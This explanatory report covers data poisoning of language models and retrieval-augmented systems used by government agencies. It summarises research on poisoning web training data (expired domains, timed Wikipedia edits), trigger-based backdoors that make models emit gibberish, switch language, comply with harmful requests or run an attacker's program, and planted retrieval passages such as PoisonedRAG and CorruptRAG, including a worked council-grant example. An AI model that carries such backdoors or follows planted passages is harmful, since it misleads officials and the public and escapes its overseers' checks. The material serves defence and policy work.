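# Data poisoning of language models and curated data lakes in the public sector

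## Language models, data lakes and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing data so that a system that learns from it, or looks things up in it, gives wrong or harmful outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers corrupted a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

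Officials now ask questions of large language models, programs that generate text by predicting the next word. The answers depend on two bodies of data that nobody in the office has read in full: the text a company used to train the model, and the agency's own files and records.

### From web text to assistant

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it from the public web. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the token that came next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) to reduce a penalty of −log p. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a penalty of 4.6. The penalty doesn't measure whether the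 text is true, so if most pages about a tax return give the wrong deadline, the model lowers its penalty by learning the wrong deadline.

The training corpus is too large for people to check. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60,000 years to read that. Developers therefore use software to collect and filter the text. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker with little money can buy a lapsed address on such a list and change the content that anyone downloading the dataset later will collect from it.

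Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. For InstructGPT, an early assistant model, OpenAI first trained the model to imitate ideal answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People then compared pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which one they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Post-training datasets are much smaller than the web corpus, but many people may contribute to them, and any contributor can submit bad examples or dishonest ratings.

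An agency usually buys access to a finished model, or downloads one whose parameters the developer has released, rather than training its own. It may then fine-tune the model on its own files. The model's parameters retain any faults in the original training data, and an official cannot look these up and correct them like entries in a file.

### How retrieval adds documents

A model's training data ends at some date and does not include the agency's internal files. The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents from a store and the model answers from them.

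Before any question arrives, software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and ranks the stored passages by their similarity to it, often using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It then adds the top few passages to the model's input alongside the question. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a user asks a financial assistant about a company's operating cash flow, and the system gives the model the company's quarterly results to answer from.

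Two properties of this design matter for poisoning. First, an agency can change the information the assistant uses by replacing a document, without retraining anything, and so can anyone else with permission to replace documents. Second, the ranking determines which passages the model receives. If the system passes on five passages and the correct one ranks sixth, it has no effect on the answer.

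US Army recruiters can ask a chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it, according to *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a report from the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. The chatbot draws on a curated knowledge base of approved Army processes and system guidance. "Curated" means that someone selected, cleaned and documented the material for reuse, but not necessarily that anyone verified every line.

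### What a data lake is

In a large organisation, curated material often comes from a data lake, a central store that holds data in many formats, from raw files to cleaned tables. For example, a state licensing board might collect records from county offices. The raw layer keeps all the spreadsheets, scanned forms, database exports and call logs as they arrived. Software then produces a cleaned layer by putting dates into one format, removing duplicates, rejecting impossible values and merging different spellings of the same business. Staff use this to build the curated layer, which might contain a table of active licences and a folder of current fee guidance, each with a named owner. Some vendors call the three layers bronze, silver and gold. The board keeps the raw copy so that staff can rebuild the later layers if they find a fault in the cleaning.

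People and programs find their way around the lake with three aids:

- **The metadata** is data about the data: who owns a file, when it took effect, what each column means, who may see it. It often includes provenance, the record of where data came from, who changed it and when.
- **The catalogue** gathers the metadata into a list of what the lake contains, so that an analyst can find the licence table and tell it from an abandoned draft.
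- **The search index** is a separate structure built for fast lookup. In a RAG system it holds the vectors.

All three can make an answer wrong even when every record is accurate. If somebody marks last year's fee schedule as current, the assistant quotes the wrong fee, even though the schedule correctly lists what the board charged last year. The index is also a copy, so after a clerk corrects a document, the assistant keeps using the old version until the software rebuilds that part of the index.

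MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the enterprise data work of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office covers 800 data sources and reaches about 3 million users. The Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions, is moving towards a single authoritative source for its supply-chain data. This should end many contradictions between systems, but it may also remove the second copy that would have exposed a bad entry by differing from it.

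### How far governments already use these tools

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed the heads of government IT in 51 states and territories in the summer of 2025. In NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), 82 percent said that employees in their own organisation use generative AI tools in daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. These figures are shares of chief information officers, not of state employees, and they concern the IT office rather than the whole state workforce.

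Most uses were internal, including drafting and summarising policy documents, legislation and contracts, reviewing code, and analysing budgets. States were also starting to offer the public chatbots for licensing, permits, unemployment and benefits. NASCIO found that 88 percent had rules on responsible use, but only 53 percent had data governance for generative AI, covering matters such as data sources and quality, and 41 percent required disclosure by software providers.

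The federal numbers are larger and newer. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, described its expansion from Google's Gemini to ChatGPT and Grok. Later that month, the Pentagon's top AI officer said the platform had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If the counts cover the same population, about two in three of the 3 million people with access used it that week. MeriTalk adds that the department designed the platform to bring models to data it already held, including repositories that staff previously could not use effectively.

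Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, a retrieval system that answers the public's questions from official guidance on the GOV.UK website. Its users are less likely than caseworkers to notice when an answer misstates a rule.

### What poisoning is not

Four other problems produce the same symptom, a wrong answer on the screen.

Prompt injection differs from poisoning in that it plants instructions rather than data. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved passages as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands, so a sentence inside a retrieved file can act as a command. A grant application containing a hidden instruction to recommend approval is an example of prompt injection, while a guidance note with the wrong income limit is an example of poisoning. A rough test is whether the document would also mislead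 a human clerk. The wrong income limit would, but the hidden instruction would only look odd.

The test does not settle every case, and neither does the experts' vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for attacks on the training stage. They classify planting false documents in the store behind a RAG system as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource that the system takes in while running. Yet they call the technique "knowledge base poisoning". A single planted document can also both state a falsehood and carry text that manipulates the model. For a public body, the broader use of "poisoning", which covers training data and stored documents, is more practical, because a false document stored for retrieval today may go into a fine-tuning set next year, and somebody has to find and remove it in either case.

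Data drift happens when the world changes, without any attacker. If a benefit rate goes up, for example, data that was right last year is now wrong. The usual fix is to refresh the data or retrain the model, but this can give an attacker an opening. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain them because the normal signals shift over time, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can train the detector to miss a real attack later.

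Honest error differs from poisoning only in intent. A clerk who mistakenly types 2,500 instead of 25,000 and a saboteur who does it on purpose leave the same number in the table, though its provenance sometimes shows which of them entered it. NIST's taxonomy reasonably excludes ordinary inaccuracy because it covers attacks, but an official who acts on the figure is equally wrong either way. A related problem is the data void, a topic with so little reliable material that poor sources dominate what a search or a model finds, even if nobody has falsified anything.

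A hallucination is a false statement that the model generates without a source, such as a plausible citation to a regulation that does not exist. In a RAG system, a user can often check whether the retrieved passage contains the claim. Without retrieval, the user cannot make this check, and a falsehood that the model learned from poisoned training data reads the same as one it made up.

### What an attacker may want

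Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by aim, and the aim largely decides whether anyone will notice.

An attacker may want to degrade a model's overall performance, which the taxonomy calls availability poisoning. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages blocked legitimate mail so often that it became useless. Damage of this sort usually appears in standard accuracy measures, and office staff would complain about it.

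A targeted attack changes the output on a few chosen inputs without changing the others. Suppose an agency tests its assistant on 1,000 questions, and an attacker has corrupted its answers on one topic, which only two of the questions cover. Measured accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which looks like noise. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks notoriously hard to defend against. They also describe a broader variant that affects everyone who shares certain features. In government, that group might be all applicants from one district or all firms of one type.

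A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, phrase or situation. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier then gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase that produces a false summary or switches off the model's refusals. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned system does what the attacker intended. That rate can be high while the model behaves normally on every input without the trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger may see nothing wrong.

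Backdoors require more of the attacker, who must corrupt the training data and also get the trigger into a later input. The second step is an obstacle for many targets, but less so for a public body, which invites strangers to send it forms, letters and consultation responses and then uses software to summarise them.

### Where false data can enter

Between an original source and an official's screen, false data can get in at these points:

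1. Public web pages and datasets, before a model developer collects them.
2. The example answers and human ratings that developers use in post-training.
3. A ready-made model from a third party, if someone tampered with its parameters or its training data before the agency obtained it.
4. The agency's own fine-tuning set.
5. Forms, sensor readings, contractors' feeds and other agencies' files, as they arrive in the raw layer of the data lake.
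6. The cleaning step, through a faulty or altered rule for matching, converting or rejecting records.
7. The curated layer, through anyone with the right to edit, add or delete.
8. The catalogue and metadata, through a false date, owner or status.
9. The search index, through passages that someone planted or tuned to rank highly, or through old copies that no one rebuilt.
10. Live web pages and other outside sources that the system consults while it answers.
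11. The assistant's own earlier output, when staff file a wrong summary in the lake and the system later retrieves it as a source.

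## The view that training data is the main weakness

People who see training data as the main weakness point out that a public body that licenses a commercial language model also gets whatever the model absorbed in training. A false document in an agency's own store misleads that agency's staff until someone replaces it, whereas a backdoor in a commercial model reaches every customer at once, and they must all wait for the supplier to find the fault and retrain the model. On a shared platform such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, a backdoor could affect millions of users.

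Changing supplier may not help much, because developers collect text from the same web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 percent of the available documents in the open pretraining corpus Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Commercial developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders cannot measure how far their corpora overlap. An attacker needs no access to any agency's systems to poison web text.

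The case holds only if outsiders can get text of their choosing into a training corpus and can insert enough of it to change a model.

### Buying expired web addresses

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and measured the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could alter the data in practice.

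In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys lapsed domain names whose web addresses are listed in a dataset. The maintainer saw the original page when adding its address, but a developer who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever the new owner has put there. Buying one domain name gives the attacker control of every listed address under it.

Carlini and colleagues looked up the price of the expired domains in ten popular image datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of each dataset, or about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M and 0.1 percent of a newer dataset, COYO-700M. The COYO figure dates from the day the dataset was released. Compiling the list had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had already lapsed.

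The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the data. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server only replied that the file did not exist. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 percent) in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. In 60 percent of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the label that the attacker wanted.

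This evidence is indirect for an agency that uses a text assistant, because the datasets held images. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs of past attacks of this kind and found none.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, does apply to text. Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live pages and publishes complete copies instead. Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit will probably miss the copy unless the attacker times it.

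The program that copies Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot works through them in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the time at which it starts. An article copied d hours into the last snapshot will therefore be copied about d hours into the next one. An attacker can use this to time a false edit just before the article is copied, and the snapshot will keep the false version even if an editor corrects the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues predicted most copying times to within roughly 30 minutes. They allowed about another 30 minutes for uncertainty in the true copying time, so an attacker's timing could be off by about an hour. About 32 percent of reversions take longer than that. After subtracting the edits that would come too late and those that editors would undo too early, they estimated that an attacker could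 poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles.

The estimate comes entirely from public edit logs, because the researchers thought it unethical to vandalise anything. They concede that limits on editing speed and account bans would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5 percent. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and a patient attacker could try the same article before every snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the most vulnerable reached 25.3 percent.

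### What has changed since

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes the hash of each image, and the download software discards any image that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the datasets now publish such hashes. They also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But a strict check also discards a great deal of harmless data, because websites routinely resize and recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first published their warning had no hashes.

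For Wikipedia, the paper proposes copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90 percent, of articles against a single badly timed edit. The paper also proposes holding each snapshot for a day and then applying the editors' corrections, which would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either remedy.

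Neither remedy helps with the rest of the web, where there is no trusted original to compare a page with. Graf and colleagues examined comments as one obvious route for planting text. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced real comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages and ran these through the software that prepared Dolma 3. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9 percent of cases, and 5.5 percent of the extracted pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13 percent.

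An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random. Most of those pages have no comment box, so an attacker who posted only where comments were open would need about 6,300 comments by the same figures, which automated software could easily post. The true number could be much higher, because many sites block bots in ways that the page's code doesn't show, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter than Dolma's.

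### How many documents it takes

Until recently, the simple reply to all this was that poisoned text would be too diluted to matter. Experimenters usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent, which is a lot of text when the corpus is very large. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, so even 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would be about 0.004 percent of the corpus. On the old assumption that an attack needs a fixed share, that is far too little, and the problem shrinks as models grow.

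In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each.

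The backdoor was crude. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

To measure this, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 opening passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text it wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p, the penalty used in training. If every token in a text had a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity. The team judged that an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

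The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each model, even though the larger models had been trained on far more clean text by then.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. A share of 0.1 percent would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. The older assumption therefore overstated the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of about 620, at least for this backdoor and this model.

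Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. That can't fully explain why the attack survives, because it also held up when they kept the model the same size and quadrupled the clean data. A likely further reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples that would counteract what it learned from the poisoned documents.

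If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pages rather than their share of the corpus, a larger corpus is easier to poison, because it includes more pages that outsiders can edit and the attacker still needs only about 250 of them.

### German answers and harmful requests

Gibberish is a special case, so the team also tested whether poisoning could make a model switch languages. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resumed its training from a saved halfway point, and mixed in texts that switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen.

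They then resumed training from three points, and by the last of these the model had trained on four times as much clean text as by the first. From each point, they used only poisoned batches. (A batch is the group of texts that the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.) The backdoor was strong after four batches in every case. But each batch held 1,024 texts, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned texts, 16 times the well-known figure of 250. The team suspects that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive adjustments, in which case putting so many poisoned texts in one batch wastes most of them. Even so, "near-constant" means only that the required number changes little with scale, not that 250 documents can teach a model anything an attacker likes.

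The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the stage an agency or its contractor is most likely to carry out. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it. When a similar phrase replaced the trigger, the model still refused 93 percent.

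The team fitted a formula to these results. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the attack success rate is about

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

For a given success rate, β then grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing n from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds ln(5/3) / −ln(0.86) poisoned examples, which is between three and four. The team warns that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so this one is a summary of their runs, not a general law.

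The team got a similar result for the switch to German with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The fine-tuning settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team made each parameter update larger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20.

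Earlier work had suggested this too. Souly and colleagues recount that Wan and colleagues (2023) needed only 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an older language model, treat arbitrary phrases as negative. Bowen and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports that conclusion with a small experiment on adapters, sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model. Five poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96 percent on a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 percent on one with 1.5 billion.

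### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, so their results do not show that 250 documents can poison a model of any size. Graf and colleagues come close to claiming this when they write that the number suffices "regardless of model or dataset size". The datasets in the tests spanned a 43-fold range, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. A model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens, a further 42-fold increase. The number of documents needed stayed flat over the first range and may well stay flat over the second, but that is an extrapolation, and the commercial models that governments license are beyond the tested range.

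The team also measured its pretraining backdoors before any realistic post-training, and survival through that stage is a separate question.

The choice of behaviour also matters. Gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model and the easiest for a user to notice, since a caseworker who gets a screen of random characters will report a fault. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage in a benefits office needs the model to give a plausible wrong answer, and the 2026 experiments suggest that harder behaviours take more poisoned data to teach.

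Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in a model that operates a computer by typing commands. The model was meant to download and run the attacker's program when a file path contained a certain company name. Many of the poisoned documents stated this rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, so they contained nothing as conspicuous as gibberish. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent poison, and gave each model 32 attempts at every test request. The largest model ran the attacker's command in at least one attempt on 92.7 percent of requests, and the smallest did so on 13.1 percent.

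That agrees with Bowen and colleagues about model size, though all of these models are smaller than Souly's largest. At 0.1 percent, the poison was 100 million tokens, more than 200 times Souly's 420,000. The 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command on some requests when Hu and colleagues cut the rate to 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens. However, their results do not suggest that 250 documents would reliably produce this behaviour.

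Fine-tuning experiments show a similar spread. *SilentCall* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make a hidden call to a software tool when it saw a trigger. Over 161 runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, which supports Souly and colleagues. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had needed fewer than 100 to switch to German.

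The number of poisoned examples does not always determine whether an attack works. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, again planting German answers to a trigger, and changed only the batch size. With batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, the model never answered the trigger in German in nine runs. With batches of 256, the highest rates of German answers in three runs were 24, 2 and 24 percent. An attacker cannot see or choose such settings, so a number of poisoned examples that works in one developer's training run may fail in another's.

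The share of poisoned data does matter if the aim is to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's perplexity on clean text rises by roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a vary with model size and training progress. To study this effect, they needed larger shares than a backdoor requires. The near-constant count of poisoned documents applies to narrow behaviours tied to a trigger.

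### Teaching a false belief

A public body probably has most reason to fear a false statement that appears without any trigger, such as a wrong eligibility rule given to everyone who asks. Here the clean text does compete with the poisoned text. If thousands of pages give the correct income limit for a benefit, each one pushes the model towards the right answer, and an attacker may have to match or nearly match their number. Souly's experiments don't address this case.

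*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents asserting 40 false facts. They then scored how far the model accepted the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1. One document per fact gave a score of 0.08. With 100 documents per fact, the score rose to 0.28, but the model still rejected most of the claims. Raising the number to 500 added only another 0.04.

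Graf and colleagues had more success with preferences, which are less clear-cut than facts. They planted short exchanges that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and checked which of two otherwise identical sentences the model rated more probable. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 52.5 percent of the time. With 0.001 percent poison, or about 520,000 tokens, this rose to 63.7 percent before post-training. A model with 65 million parameters shifted by only 3 points at the same rate, but its corpus was smaller, so 0.001 percent was just 26,000 tokens. The smaller shift would be expected if the amount of poison matters more than its share, although the larger model may also have learned better.

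An attacker would therefore do best where little competing text exists. Graf and colleagues raise this concern about languages with little text online, where planted material can make up a larger share of a model's training data. The same reasoning applies to data voids in English, which are common in government. A county's rules on septic tank permits, for example, may be explained on only three pages, compared with many thousands for income tax.

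## The view that retrieved documents are the main weakness

An attacker who wants a language model to learn a false income limit has to compete with every web page that gives the correct one. In a retrieval system, the model answers from a handful of passages, often five, so a planted document competes only with the few genuine ones retrieved with it.

People who see retrieved documents as the main weakness also point to speed and access. Poisoned training text does nothing until a developer collects it, trains a model on it and releases the model. A document in an agency's store can change answers as soon as the software indexes it, with no retraining. The attacker needs little technical skill, only a way to get text into the store.

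Much of the research on attacking these systems concerns this step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 135 works for *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 64 of them mainly about attacks. In 42 of those 64, the attacker plants material before retrieval. The count measures researchers' interest, not how often anyone attacks a real system.

### How a question selects its passages

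A program called an embedding model produces the vectors that a retrieval system compares. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. In this example, the question becomes (2, 1, 2) and a passage on the same subject becomes (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each vector has length 3, so the cosine similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. A passage about library fines with the vector (1, 2, −2) scores 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Some systems skip the division and rank passages by the sum, called the dot product. The language model receives the k passages with the highest scores, and the system's designers choose k.

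The relevance score reflects what a passage is about, not who wrote it or whether it is true, so a false statement about a savings limit is as relevant to a question about that limit as a true one.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described what an attacker has to achieve. The attacker chooses a target question Q and a wrong answer R, then adds a passage P to the store D. Let E(Q; D ∪ {P}) be the k passages that the software retrieves for Q once P is in the store. The passage must meet two conditions:

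- **Retrieval:** P is in E(Q; D ∪ {P}), so it ranks among the top k for the target question.
- **Generation:** the model answers R when P is the only passage it receives.

The second condition leaves out the genuine passages that will normally accompany P. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if a passage misleads the model on its own, it is also more likely to do so alongside genuine ones.

The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high but contains no answer, while a plain false statement may rank too low to reach the model. The researchers therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one for each condition. In their stricter setting, where the attacker could not see the store or query the retrieval software or the model, the first part was just the question. A language model wrote the second part, about 30 words long, and typically needed two or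 three attempts at most.

The team tested 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections, whose stores held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. They planted five passages per question, the same number the system retrieved. In the stricter setting, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions. Across all eight models tested, the rate ranged from 88 to 99 percent. Without an attack, PaLM 2 answered 70 to 83 percent of the questions correctly.

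For each question, the planted text made up fewer than two in every million passages. The size of the store hardly matters, because the model never receives most of it. The attack still succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of questions with a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

They also tested each part of the passage separately on the first collection. With only the repeated question, planted passages filled the top five places, but the attack success rate was 3 percent. With only the false claim, planted passages took about half of those places, and the success rate was 69 percent.

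These rates need a small correction because the team counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. GPT-4 sometimes wrote that the wrong answer was true only "in an alternate universe", a phrase from the planted text. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the attack's success rate on the first collection fell from 97 to 92 percent.

A bigger concern is that five planted passages can fill all five places and leave the model nothing genuine to read. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filtering retrieved passages, repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo with 50 passages retrieved per question. At least 45 were not planted for the question, yet the attack succeeded on 67, 87 and 64 percent of questions in the three collections.

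### A benefits question with two planted passages

Suppose a council offers a heating grant to households with savings of up to £6,000. Someone gets two short notes into the council's document store that both give the limit as £16,000. A resident then asks the council's assistant how much a household can have in savings and still get the grant. The scores below are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Limit stated |
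|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted note A | 0.93 | £16,000 |
| 2 | Planted note B | 0.91 | £16,000 |
| 3 | Council guidance on the savings limit | 0.87 | £6,000 |
| 4 | Council guidance on what counts as savings | 0.79 | None |
| 5 | Council guidance on how to apply | 0.72 | None |
| 6 | Guidance on a different grant | 0.61 | Not retrieved |

The planted notes rank above the official guidance because they answer only the question asked, in nearly the same words, while the official passage also covers couples, exceptions and appeals. All three genuine passages about the grant reach the model, but only one gives the limit, so the model receives the wrong figure twice and the right one once.

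Zou and colleagues measured how often this mixture misleads the model. With one planted passage among the five, the model gave the wrong answer to between 44 and 54 percent of questions, depending on the collection. The range was 64 to 76 percent with two planted passages and 88 to 93 percent with four. Genuine passages therefore reduce the number of wrong answers but don't reliably prevent them.

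The planted notes scored higher than they needed to. Any score above 0.61 would have got both in, because the council has only three passages about this grant and the other two places would otherwise have gone to unrelated material. Even in large stores, searches often return irrelevant passages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked the top five passages for each of 50 ordinary questions and found that fewer than three were relevant in most cases.

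### From five passages to one

Planting five passages per question takes more work than planting one, and a person reviewing the store is more likely to notice them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to a single passage. Under this limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52 to 83 percent of questions across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. Their method, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 84 to 98 percent. Its passage presents the correct answer as out of date and the wrong one as the latest information. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five.

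Other researchers have made the single passage more elaborate. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, which supports the false answer with an invented chain of evidence and an appeal to authority. The team tested it on six models, and it also works on questions that require combining several facts. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage that tells a short story in which invented events overturn the old answer and several institutions endorse the new one. On four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 61 to 91 percent of questions.

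Lu and colleagues also tested the earlier methods on the same four models. AuthChain succeeded on 53 to 83 percent of questions and CorruptRAG on 28 to 77 percent, far below the rates CorruptRAG's inventors reported. The difference could come from the models, the retrieval software or the way each team judged success. Lu's stores were also tiny, holding 115 to 9,139 genuine passages, and each rate comes from a single run. Several teams have shown that one poisoned passage can be enough, but how often it will succeed in a particular system is hard to predict.

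A passage that announces a change is a particular problem for government, because governments do change their rules. Benefit rates rise every year, and agencies use retrieval partly so that a new figure replaces the one the model learned in training. If the council really raised its limit to £16,000, the assistant would be wrong to ignore the notice, but a model can't tell a real notice from the planted notes from the wording alone.

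The attacker only has to guess roughly what people will ask. When Zou and colleagues had a language model reword the questions before retrieval, the attack still succeeded on 79 to 93 percent of them. Public bodies also publish lists of frequently asked questions, which an attacker could use as a guide. Xu and colleagues describe a method, UniC-RAG, that groups many likely questions and writes a small set of texts to cover them all. Other methods in their survey make the system refuse to answer, which could keep people from a service without telling them anything false.

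All of these experiments used questions with short factual answers, such as who wrote a song, but the answers to many questions in a benefits office depend on age, income and household. Chang and colleagues note that they have not explored reasoning tasks or open-ended questions. The models tested are also older or smaller than the best commercial ones now available, which may handle conflicting passages better.

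### Agents that search the web

A deep-research agent is a program that splits a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches often return the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to some of them. This weakens the argument that an agent is safer than a system that reads five passages because one bad page should matter less among dozens.

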